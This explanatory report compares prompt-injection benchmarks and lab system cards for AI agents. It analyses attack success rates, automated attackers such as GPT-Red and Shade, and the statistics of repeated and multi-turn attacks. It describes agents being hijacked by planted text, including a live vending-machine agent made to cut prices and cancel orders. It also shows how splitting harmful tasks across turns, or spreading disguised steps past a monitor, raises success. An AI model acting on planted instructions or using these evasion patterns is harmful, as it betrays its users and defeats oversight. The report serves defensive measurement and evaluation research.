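*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in an agent that types commands into a terminal. It combined 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up servers, with 56 attacks. It tags what the agent reads with one of 12 channels, including ordinary files, configuration files, logs and error messages, so that when planted text takes over the agent, researchers can trace how it got in.

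INFUSE also scores each run in two ways. An AI judge looks for any sign that the agent acted on the planted instructions, even partly, and found this in an average of 19.6% of runs. Software looks for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file, and found it in 15.4%. In a sample that deliberately included many hard cases, the AI judge missed 24 of the 60 takeovers that people had identified.

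GPT-5 had a rate of 26%. It often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job, and it completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the planted instructions or run into some other problem, so a tester would learn very little about injection by counting refusals.

The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had the next lowest rate, 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 41.9%.

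#### When the user makes the final decision

Sometimes the agent only recommends something and the user decides. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only when a user simulated by a model approved the option that the planted text promoted. Compared with neutral text in the same place, the attacks raised approvals by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. Real users may be harder to persuade than simulated ones.

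### Why the rates can't be ranked together

The four main tests from 2026 differ in almost everything that affects the rate.

| Test | What counts as a success | The rate is a share of | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Arena | Harmful action carried out and, in most scenarios, hidden | All attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| StakeBench | Attacker's goal achieved through an action | Runs, with three per case | 42% to 69% |
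| LivePI | Attacker's goal achieved because of the planted content | Cases, with one run each | 11% to 30% |
| INFUSE | Agent acted on the planted text, even partly | Runs | 8% to 42%, without the runs cut short |

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. More runs wouldn't fix the mismatch, just as more patients wouldn't fix that study.

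The Arena tested models from 2025, and newer ones can be much safer. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. None of the four tests covers models released since June 2026, for which the laboratories themselves often report lower attack success rates.

The Arena reported the lowest success rates even though its participants could revise their attacks and had a financial reason to do so, while the other three tests mostly used attacks written in advance. Its rates were lower partly because the denominator included every participant's failed experiments.

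Success rates are higher when a test uses attacks that have already worked. The replay used 2,679 such attacks, and their success rate ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks, of which a little over 3% succeeded. Zou and colleagues then used the data to build a benchmark whose attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time.

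The choice of attacks can also distort comparisons between models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look more secure than they are.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. INFUSE's average rate ranged from 5% on an image-processing task to 52% on a technical-writing task. For separate experiments on defences, the team picked tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, and the rate without any defence rose from 19.6% to 58.2%.

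Safeguards and settings differ too. The Arena switched off companies' filters and, for most models, the option to reason before acting. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) ran AgentDojo with a defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result. It also used 949 cases instead of the original 629, so its AgentDojo rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

The software around the model may matter as much as any of these factors. INFUSE repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models. Only 22% worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because an attack that worked once won't always work again, even on the same agent.

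#### How the denominator changes the figure

Suppose a tester gives the clinic's agent ten tasks and tries 20 planted texts on each, for 200 attempts in all. Six attempts succeed, four of them on one task and one on each of two others. The tester then repeats those six, and four work again.

| What the tester reports | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that worked | 6 of 200 | 3% |
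| Share of tasks where at least one attempt worked | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Share of successful attempts that worked again | 4 of 6 | 67% |

All three figures describe the same agent. The Arena's results show the same effect. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in every one of those scenarios.

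If the clinic is worried about its agent coming across a planted page by chance, the share of attempts that succeed is closer to what it needs. If someone is targeting the clinic and can keep trying, the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeds is more relevant. How quickly that share grows with repeated attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent.

#### Patterns that survive the differences

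Claude models had the lowest rates in the Arena and LivePI and, excluding the shortened runs, tied for the lowest in INFUSE. A Gemini model had the highest rate in all three. The tests used different versions of these models, so the results are better evidence about the companies' training at the time than about any product on sale now.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to how hard it was to take over. In the Arena, models with higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge had slightly lower attack success rates, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. In INFUSE, GPT-5 was about three times as vulnerable as the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

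### What a comparable measurement would need

A fair comparison would test complete agents, because the same model can behave very differently in different software. Each agent would face the same tasks and attackers' goals, once with its normal safeguards and once without. The goals should range from harmless ones, such as changing a shopping recommendation, to serious ones, such as leaking private files. Success rates should be reported separately for each goal, because how often attackers can change a recommendation doesn't show how often they can steal data.

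The testers would also need to agree on what an attacker can write. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for turning ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, sets explicit rules. In its terminal tasks, attackers may not alter messages from the computer or files that the agent wrote.

Tests should give attackers the same budget of time, money and attempts for every agent, and have them develop new attacks for each one. Reporting how many tasks they broke after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be more informative than a single rate. Reporting the cost of the first success would also help, since the laboratories and the security engineers disagree mainly about how expensive a working attack is.

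For each run, testers could record separately whether the agent started the attacker's task, finished it, hid it from the user, and completed the user's task. Anyone could then use the same data to calculate a rate by WASP's definition or the Arena's. Testers should also run the same tasks without planted text, to identify harmful actions that the agent would have taken anyway.

Evaluations should also record incomplete runs separately. When the final check of a terminal task times out, *MetaPI* records an evaluation error instead of a failed task. A similar rule for attacks would have kept Claude Sonnet 4.6's unfinished runs in INFUSE from looking like resistance. Where an AI judge decides the result, people should check a sample of its decisions.

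Finally, confirming that a rate is low takes many runs. Testers would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and that result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

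## Whether training teaches models to ignore instructions in what they read

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that planted instructions redirected its new model GPT-6 Astra in 0.21% of internal tests. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported that an automated attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts on coding tasks given to Claude Opus 5, with the product's scanners for planted text switched off. Both companies work hard to make their models resist prompt injection. The tests differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably comes from how the attackers prepared, so it is hard to tell how much the models have learned.

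### What the training rewards

One method teaches a model to rank instructions by their source, a ranking OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. The system and the developer rank above the user, as they do in Codex's role labels, and text in a web page or tool result has no authority of its own. Training teaches the model what the labels mean by presenting conflicts between sources and rewarding the answer that follows the higher-ranked one. If the clinic's developer forbids sending patient files to private accounts and an employee asks for that, the model is rewarded for declining, but it is rewarded for helping when no instructions conflict.

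A ranking is only useful if the model notices when text contains instructions. Developers can give it practice at this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They plant hostile instructions in the files or pages the model needs for a task. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the defending models earn their reward by both resisting the attack and completing the original task. Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by stopping work at the first odd sentence.

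This kind of training uses up a lot of attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI had already built an automated attacker for its Atlas browser. GPT-Red is a more general one, and OpenAI spent about as much computing power on it as on some of its largest training runs for turning a raw model into a product. It trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models together:

1. A scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.
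2. GPT-Red writes a text, observes how a defender responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
4. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors to do the same for each of its main models since GPT-5.3.

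GPT-Red seems to be a very good attacker. In OpenAI's copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, though OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

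Training against such an attacker clearly helps models resist the attacks it finds. An early version of the attacker found a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model.

### Instructions that an agent should follow

An agent that ignored every instruction in what it read would fail at some of the tasks users give it. Suppose the clinic's employee asks it to prepare a claim according to an insurer's website, and the site has an instruction to attach a referral letter. The instruction is in untrusted content, but the employee wants the agent to follow it. A coding agent likewise has to follow a project's notes on how to run its tests. The skill developers want is closer to working out which instructions serve the user's request.

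Training can make a model follow too many of the instructions it reads, or too few. GPT-5 was vulnerable in *INFUSE* partly because it treated planted instructions as a necessary part of its task. A model trained on thousands of hostile web pages and few helpful ones could instead leave out the referral letter. Rewarding task completion guards against this only if some training tasks depend on instructions the agent finds while working. Otherwise, a model can earn full reward while ignoring every instruction it finds.

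OpenAI acknowledges that a "model that does less is naturally harder to attack". It tested GPT-5.6 for lost abilities and unnecessary refusals and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it published no figures for these checks. Anthropic's injection tests measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often the same model ignores a legitimate instruction, so a low attack success rate could in principle be partly due to excessive caution.

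### Anthropic's rates by surface

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares four of the company's models in three agent environments: browser, coding and computer use. The browser test used attacks written by human experts and allowed ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The other two tests used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios.

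Anthropic ran each test with and without added safeguards. Its probes check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode, used in the browser test, combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

| Model | Browser: model alone → auto mode | Coding: model alone → probes | Computer use: model alone → probes |
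|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% |

The rates for the models alone are better evidence about training. On the same tests, they fell between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by a factor of about 8 in the browser and about 13 on the other two surfaces. But the models differ in more than their injection training, and Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effects of the other differences.

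General ability is unlikely to explain the improvement. Mythos 5 is much more capable than Sonnet 5, yet browser attacks succeeded against it about thirty times as often. It was nearly as vulnerable in the browser as Opus 4.8, although it did well on the other surfaces. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. What it had learned evidently didn't carry over to every surface.

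Attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran with auto mode, which led The Decoder to suggest that browser-based injection might be solved. That result depended on both the model and auto mode, since attackers broke 11 scenarios without auto mode. Auto mode made an even larger difference for Opus 4.8, cutting the number of broken scenarios from 81 to 1.

Safeguards also accounted for most of the progress in an earlier browser test, which gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic found that 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5 alone. Improved safeguards reduced these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%. Anthropic changed the attacks, the environments and the number of attempts before testing Opus 4.8, so the rise from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that the models got worse.

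#### Corrections and fallbacks in September

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had left reasoning on in its earlier tests of the Claude 5 models "without thinking". With reasoning off, 3.57% of attack attempts on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded, compared with 0.18% with it on. But reasoning is not a dependable protection, since Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable with it (31.5%) than without it (17.8%) in the July browser test.

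The September tests also included fallbacks for the first time. When a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk in a request to Fable 5.1, the software can pass the request to an older model, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Planted text in coding tasks often triggers this classifier, so this safeguard can send an injection to a model that is worse at resisting it.

In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

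The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have contained the most effective attacks, so the results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. A fair comparison would send the same attacks to both models with the fallback switched off.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Fallback models were involved in 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The rate for Fable 5 was 6.04%, whereas the rate for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, was 29.7% in July. The September test used 110 environments instead of 129 and allowed fallbacks, so the changes to the test probably explain much of the difference.

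These are not Anthropic's latest models. It upgraded both lines in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced.

### Direct and indirect attacks on OpenAI's models

OpenAI measures direct and indirect injection separately. In a direct attack, a user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer, for instance by getting a shop's chatbot to grant a discount its developer has ruled out. This differs slightly from direct misuse, because the request may be harmless in itself. An indirect attack uses text planted in the content the model reads.

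The table gives failure rates for both, along with the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions.

| Model | Direct, OpenAI's test | Indirect, OpenAI's test | Indirect, Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 8.5% |

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks as on direct ones. For Astra the ratio is about 20, though the direct rate is so close to zero that rounding makes this imprecise. The gap suggests that resisting injection takes more than one skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol almost never let a user overrule the developer but still had a noticeable problem with indirect attacks, such as instructions in a web page.

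The difference may arise because the ranking is enough to resolve a direct attack, where the conflict is between two labelled speakers, but not an attack in a web page. The user has asked the agent to use the page's text, so the model also has to decide which parts are information, which are instructions that belong to the task, and which are an attack.

The gap is still weaker evidence than its size suggests. OpenAI didn't use the same requests in both tests, so the indirect scenarios may be harder, or GPT-Red may be better at writing indirect attacks. Both rates also fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, as we would expect if the same training helps with both. The figures best fit the view that these are two related skills, which developers can train by similar methods but have to test separately. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about injection and harmful requests. A much cleaner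 test would place the same unwanted instructions in a user's message and in a tool result, within otherwise identical tasks.

The training looks less effective against outside attacks. GPT-5.6 was the first model that OpenAI trained on attacks from the finished version of GPT-Red, its own attacker. Anthropic reported that, on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The extra training made almost no difference against attacks that people had written elsewhere, though GPT-5.5 had already received some training of the same kind, which may have left less room for improvement.

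Astra's fall to 8.5% is therefore more encouraging than its near-perfect internal scores. It suggests that at least some of what Astra learned applies to attacks from other sources. However, Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the fall may not be due to training alone.

### What zero successes in 129 scenarios permits

A result of zero leaves room for a true rate above zero. Suppose that attackers would succeed in a share p of all scenarios like the ones Anthropic tested, and that the 129 scenarios are independent samples. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^129. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

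(1 − p)^129 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Anthropic's result of no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of 1%, which would produce that result more than a quarter of the time. Rates well above 2.3% are hard to reconcile with it. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives approximately the same 2.3% limit.

The ten attempts at each scenario share a task, an environment and an attacker's goal, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Using all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23%, but that bound is valid only if the attempts at a scenario are independent.

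The bound applies to scenarios in which the agent definitely sees an attack, because Anthropic chose its environments to ensure this. Most web pages that an employee's agent opens contain no attack, so the 2.3% figure does not directly measure the danger of ordinary browsing.

The main difficulty is the assumption that samples are independent, because attackers don't choose their texts at random. Confidence intervals account for random variation in sampling from one set of attacks, but not for the possibility that a better attacker will appear.

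In Anthropic's September coding tests, the attack success rate differed greatly between two versions of Shade. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of 8,000 attempts on Opus 5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.1% if the attempts are treated as independent. Gray Swan then tried a new version on the same 40 scenarios, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

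Critics often object that static attacks make a model look more secure than it is. Anthropic agrees and warns that fixed datasets can create "a false sense of security".

The Gray Swan benchmark stays fixed between updates. After an update added attacks from a newer competition, the chance of breaking Opus 5 within fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, and the rate reported for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 20.0% to 27.0%. The newer attacks may not fully explain these increases, because the updated version also has different scenarios and Opus 5's second test included fallbacks.

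The laboratories' other tests use attackers that adapt, to varying degrees. Shade was trained directly on the computer-use scenarios. For coding, Gray Swan trained the older Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to the models it was attacking.

Anthropic's July card also calls the browser test adaptive. The September card no longer uses the word and says the attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7. If testers prepared the July attacks in a similar way, the zero in 129 shows that Opus 5 and auto mode withstood attacks developed against an older model. Anthropic doesn't report a browser test in which attackers developed attacks specifically to get past auto mode.

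OpenAI's internal scores raise a related problem. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and then tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so the defender had been updated more recently than the attacker. OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of training, which is good practice, but it tested the model with the same attacker it had used to train it. For its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It doesn't describe a similar precaution for its internal injection test.

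The new version of Shade is the closest thing to an unfamiliar attacker in either company's results. Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded on coding tasks, again with reasoning on.

| Model | Older Shade | New Shade | New Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
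| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The fallback model doesn't explain Opus 5's poor result here. In the test with the older Shade, the fallback, Opus 4.8, had answered 57% of Opus 5's requests. If that share was about the same with the new attacker, Shade must have succeeded in at least 79% of the attempts that Opus 5 handled itself. Shade had no successes in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, only in those passed to its fallback model. That result is promising, but the same caveat applies about what the classifier had removed.

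Anthropic calls the test "highly permissive" and doesn't expect real attacks to do as well. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, while outsiders usually don't know the details of their target and may attract attention if they keep failing. This argument is fair when the attacker is a stranger who plants text on a web page and hopes some agent will read it.

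This argument is less convincing for a targeted attack. An attacker who knows which agent the clinic uses could buy the same product, set up a few dummy patient files and practise in private, so the clinic would see only the final attempt. GPT-Red did something very similar when it practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the live one.

The published results suggest that training has made models much harder to take over with familiar attacks, and that some of the improvement extends to unfamiliar ones. But an attacker with more practice could still get past Opus 5 most of the time, so training had not given it a general ability to recognise instructions that its user wouldn't want.

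### A test of whether the skill is general

The most useful experiment would reverse the order in which OpenAI worked. A laboratory would finish a model and its safeguards, and an outside team would then train a new attacker against the complete, unchanged product. None of the model's training data could come from that attacker. The team could train the attacker on one set of tasks but would report results from another, which would answer Anthropic's complaint about permissive tests. It would test with fallbacks on and then off, to separate the model's results from those of its substitutes.

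Repeating this with each new model would show whether training is teaching models a general skill or mostly teaching them to recognise known tricks. If the skill is general, each new attacker should start with a lower success rate than the last and need more computing power to raise it. If models are mostly learning known tricks, each new attacker should start with a high success rate that falls once the laboratory trains against it. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% looks more like the second pattern, while Astra's improvement on Gray Swan's attacks is some evidence for the first.

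A laboratory could also leave some types of attack out of training. It could train one copy of a model to ignore instructions planted in emails and web pages, train a second on those plus code comments and error messages, and give a third no injection training. Comparing how the copies handle instructions planted in error messages would show how much the training helps and how far that extends to attacks it left out. Comparisons between successive products can't isolate these effects.

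Each test should include legitimate instructions as well as hostile ones. For every page that tells the clinic's agent to send a file to a stranger, another could tell it to attach a referral letter to a claim the employee wants to submit. A model that followed neither instruction would score perfectly on today's injection tests but fail half of this one. Only the labs can run such experiments on their own best models, but outside researchers could run them on models with public weights.

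## Do small failure rates add up over a long run?

The clinic's agent might open fifty web pages to compare two insurers and do thousands of similar jobs in a year. Even a small failure rate per page could then lead to several leaked files. When people say that such risks compound, they can mean any of three different effects.

People describe three different effects as failures adding up over a long run. The first is repeated exposure, in which a longer run gives the agent more chances to fail. The second is changed odds, in which one failure makes the next more or less likely. The third is assembled harm, in which every step looks acceptable and only the combination does damage. Repeated exposure is mostly arithmetic, but measuring the other two effects takes experiments. Length can also help the defender, because an attack with many steps has more places to fail.

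### Repeated exposure

The formula for repeated attempts also works for a run in which an agent has n chances to fail. If the chances are independent and each has probability p, the probability of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When n × p is small, P is close to n × p, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles the risk.

Suppose the clinic's agent opens 50 pages per task, one page in 1,000 contains planted instructions, and each such page has a 2% chance of taking over the agent. These numbers are hypothetical.

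| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeover per page | 0.001 × 0.02 | 0.002% |
| Chance of a takeover per task | 1 − (1 − 0.00002)^50 | about 0.1% |
| Expected takeovers in 10,000 tasks | 10,000 × 0.001 | about 10 |

The clinic might accept a risk of 0.1% for any one task and still be very unhappy about ten takeovers.

The 2% applies only to pages that contain an attack, and most pages don't. Applying it to all fifty pages would overstate the risk, giving 1 − 0.98^50, or 64% per task. If someone targeting the clinic could get one planted page into every task, about 200 of the 10,000 tasks would end in a takeover. The result therefore depends as much on how common planted pages are as on how well the model resists them.

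If takeovers aren't independent, the expected number is still about ten, but the likely outcomes can be very different. About 490 of the 10,000 tasks would include a planted page. Suppose all those pages contain the same text, and the 2% is the chance that this text works on the clinic's model every time, with a 98% chance that it never works. The clinic would then have a 98% chance of no takeovers and a 2% chance of about 490. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, because copies of one model share weaknesses but also behave somewhat randomly. A year without takeovers would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the simple formula implies.

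### Repeated attempts on real models

We can check how well the formula describes an attacker who keeps trying by comparing it with tests that report both the success rate for a single attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

Anthropic published such figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, and later for Claude Opus 5 and some of OpenAI's models. The last column below shows what the formula predicts if every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. All the figures are for models that could reason first and had none of Anthropic's added safeguards, although OpenAI's public service may have had its own.

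| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row. The difference in the last row is small, and rounding explains part of it, because a rate reported as 0.2% could give a prediction from 2.2% to 3.7%. But rounding can't explain the result for Opus 4.6. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the probability that all 200 attempts would fail in a given scenario would be about 1 in 10^17, yet all 200 failed in more than a fifth of the scenarios.

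#### Easy and hard scenarios

A mixture of easy and hard scenarios can produce this pattern. If an attack works 40% of the time in five scenarios and never works in five others, the average success rate for one attempt is 20%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will break 89% of the scenarios. They will actually break almost all of the easy scenarios and none of the hard ones, which is just under 50% of the total, and more attempts can't raise this figure above 50%.

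In general, if scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the share of N scenarios that an attacker can expect to break within k attempts is

S(k) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

When an attack is tried more than once in each scenario, the average chance that at least one attempt succeeds is always lower than the simple formula predicts from the average success rate, unless all the scenarios are equally difficult.

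Opus 5's computer-use test was an extreme case of successes clustering. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, we would expect the same number of successes to be spread across about nine scenarios.

A lower average attack success rate doesn't always mean better protection from a persistent attacker. In Anthropic's older computer-use test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the first attempt 41.8% of the time with extended reasoning and 19.0% without it. After 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios with or without it. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also differed at one attempt (28.0% and 17.8%) but not at 200 (78.6% for both). The 200-attempt percentages look like shares of only 14 scenarios, so the tests could have missed a modest difference.

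#### The curve over thousands of attempts

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the mathematics of these mixtures. They used data from an attack that sends many variations of each harmful request to a chat model. The data covered 159 requests and several models, including 2024 versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini.

For any one request, the results followed 1 − (1 − p)^k. But the average over all requests rose much more slowly and approximately followed a power law:

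−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The left side is zero when success is certain, and a and b are constants for each model. Under this law, doubling the number of attempts always reduces the left side by the same proportion. For a single request, the left side would fall much faster, roughly as (1 − p)^k.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when there are enough requests with success rates very close to zero. These requests keep the average success rate down long after the attack has succeeded on all the easy ones. Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack eventually succeeded on every request, so none were very hard, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

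The attempts in this data were independent by design, so the study can't show what happens when attackers learn from their failures, as Shade does. Researchers also disagree about the exact shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law, and suggests that an apparent speed-up at large numbers of attempts comes from the limited size of the test sets. A company that has tested a hundred attempts should therefore be careful about extrapolating to ten thousand.

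#### Attempts and steps

These results measure repeated attempts rather than successive steps in one long run. In a typical repeated test, each attempt starts from the same situation, and the target model has no record of earlier failed attempts. The steps of a run share one growing context, so each step can affect the next. Compounding the success rate per attempt over the number of steps is therefore not a valid way to estimate the risk of a whole run.

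A planted page has no effect until the agent reads it, but its text then usually stays in the context and may take effect several steps later. The 2% in the clinic example should therefore cover everything that happens after the agent opens a planted page. Applying the 2% again at each later step would count the same risk many times.

### Attacks that need several steps

When an attack needs m steps to work and the agent goes along with each one with probability q, the chance of completing the whole attack is

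Q = q^m

if the steps are independent. An agent that complies 90% of the time will complete a ten-step attack only 35% of the time. For the attacker, a longer attack is less likely to succeed, which is the opposite of repeated exposure.

More steps also give a monitor more chances to detect an attack. If it detects each harmful step with probability d, it will detect at least one of m harmful steps with probability 1 − (1 − d)^m. A monitor that detects 5% of harmful steps would detect an attack with twenty harmful steps 64% of the time.

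That estimate is probably optimistic, for much the same reason as the predictions for repeated attempts. A monitor that misses one disguised step may also miss the next, so twenty steps can give it little more than one real chance to detect the attack. When the harm is assembled from many steps, each may look harmless, which makes d close to zero at every step.

Attackers can also retry. If they get r independent tries at each step, their chance of success becomes [1 − (1 − q)^r]^m. With a 50% chance per try and five steps, an attacker succeeds 3% of the time with one try per step and 51% of the time with three. An attacker whose planted page only has to get one file forwarded doesn't face a long series of steps.

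#### Splitting a harmful request over several turns

MT-AgentRisk, the benchmark from *Unsafer in Many Turns*, tests whether splitting a harmful task across several turns helps an attacker. Li and colleagues started with 365 harmful tasks for agents that use files, browsers, databases, a notes service or a terminal. They used a model to split each task into a sequence of user requests, averaging 3.2 turns, and tested six models on both the original and split versions. A judge model decided whether the agent had completed the task.

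The attack success rate rose by about 16 percentage points on average, but the increase varied widely between models. It ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from about 45% to 72%. DeepSeek had less room to rise, and its final rate of 89% was the highest of the six models.

The agents had more chances to refuse when the task was divided, and one refusal could have stopped the attack. An attack that succeeds 72% of the time over three turns would need each turn to succeed about 90% of the time (0.9³ = 73%). Each part was evidently so much easier to get past Claude than the whole task that the extra turns didn't protect it.

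However, about 70% of the sequences also hid the harmful action behind an extra layer, so some of the increase may come from this disguise rather than from the number of turns.

A smaller experiment on 70 tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Li and colleagues increased the number of turns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between five and ten. In one version they split the harmful task into more parts, and in the other they inserted simple, unrelated tasks between its parts. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose in both versions, but splitting the task further had the larger effect.

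The result for the unrelated tasks is more interesting, because they added length without adding anything to the attack. They may have separated the parts of the attack enough that Claude was less likely to connect them. Takehi and colleagues proposed a similar effect, "context dilution", for agents that examine images.

#### Letting the attacker act more often

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against long attacks from malicious users and from planted content. The benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, and an attacking model revises its approach as the agent responds.

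One experiment varied the maximum number of turns the attacker could have. When the attacker used planted text to add a harmful task to the user's own, it succeeded against GPT-4o about 80% of the time with up to five turns. Against Qwen-3, success levelled off at about 90% after three turns. Some increase follows from the definition, since an attack that works within three turns also counts as working within five. But the rise was large, and giving the attacker more turns helped it more than giving it more rounds to polish its text.

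The comparison with a single planted message gave mixed results:

| Model | One message | Attack over several turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | None |

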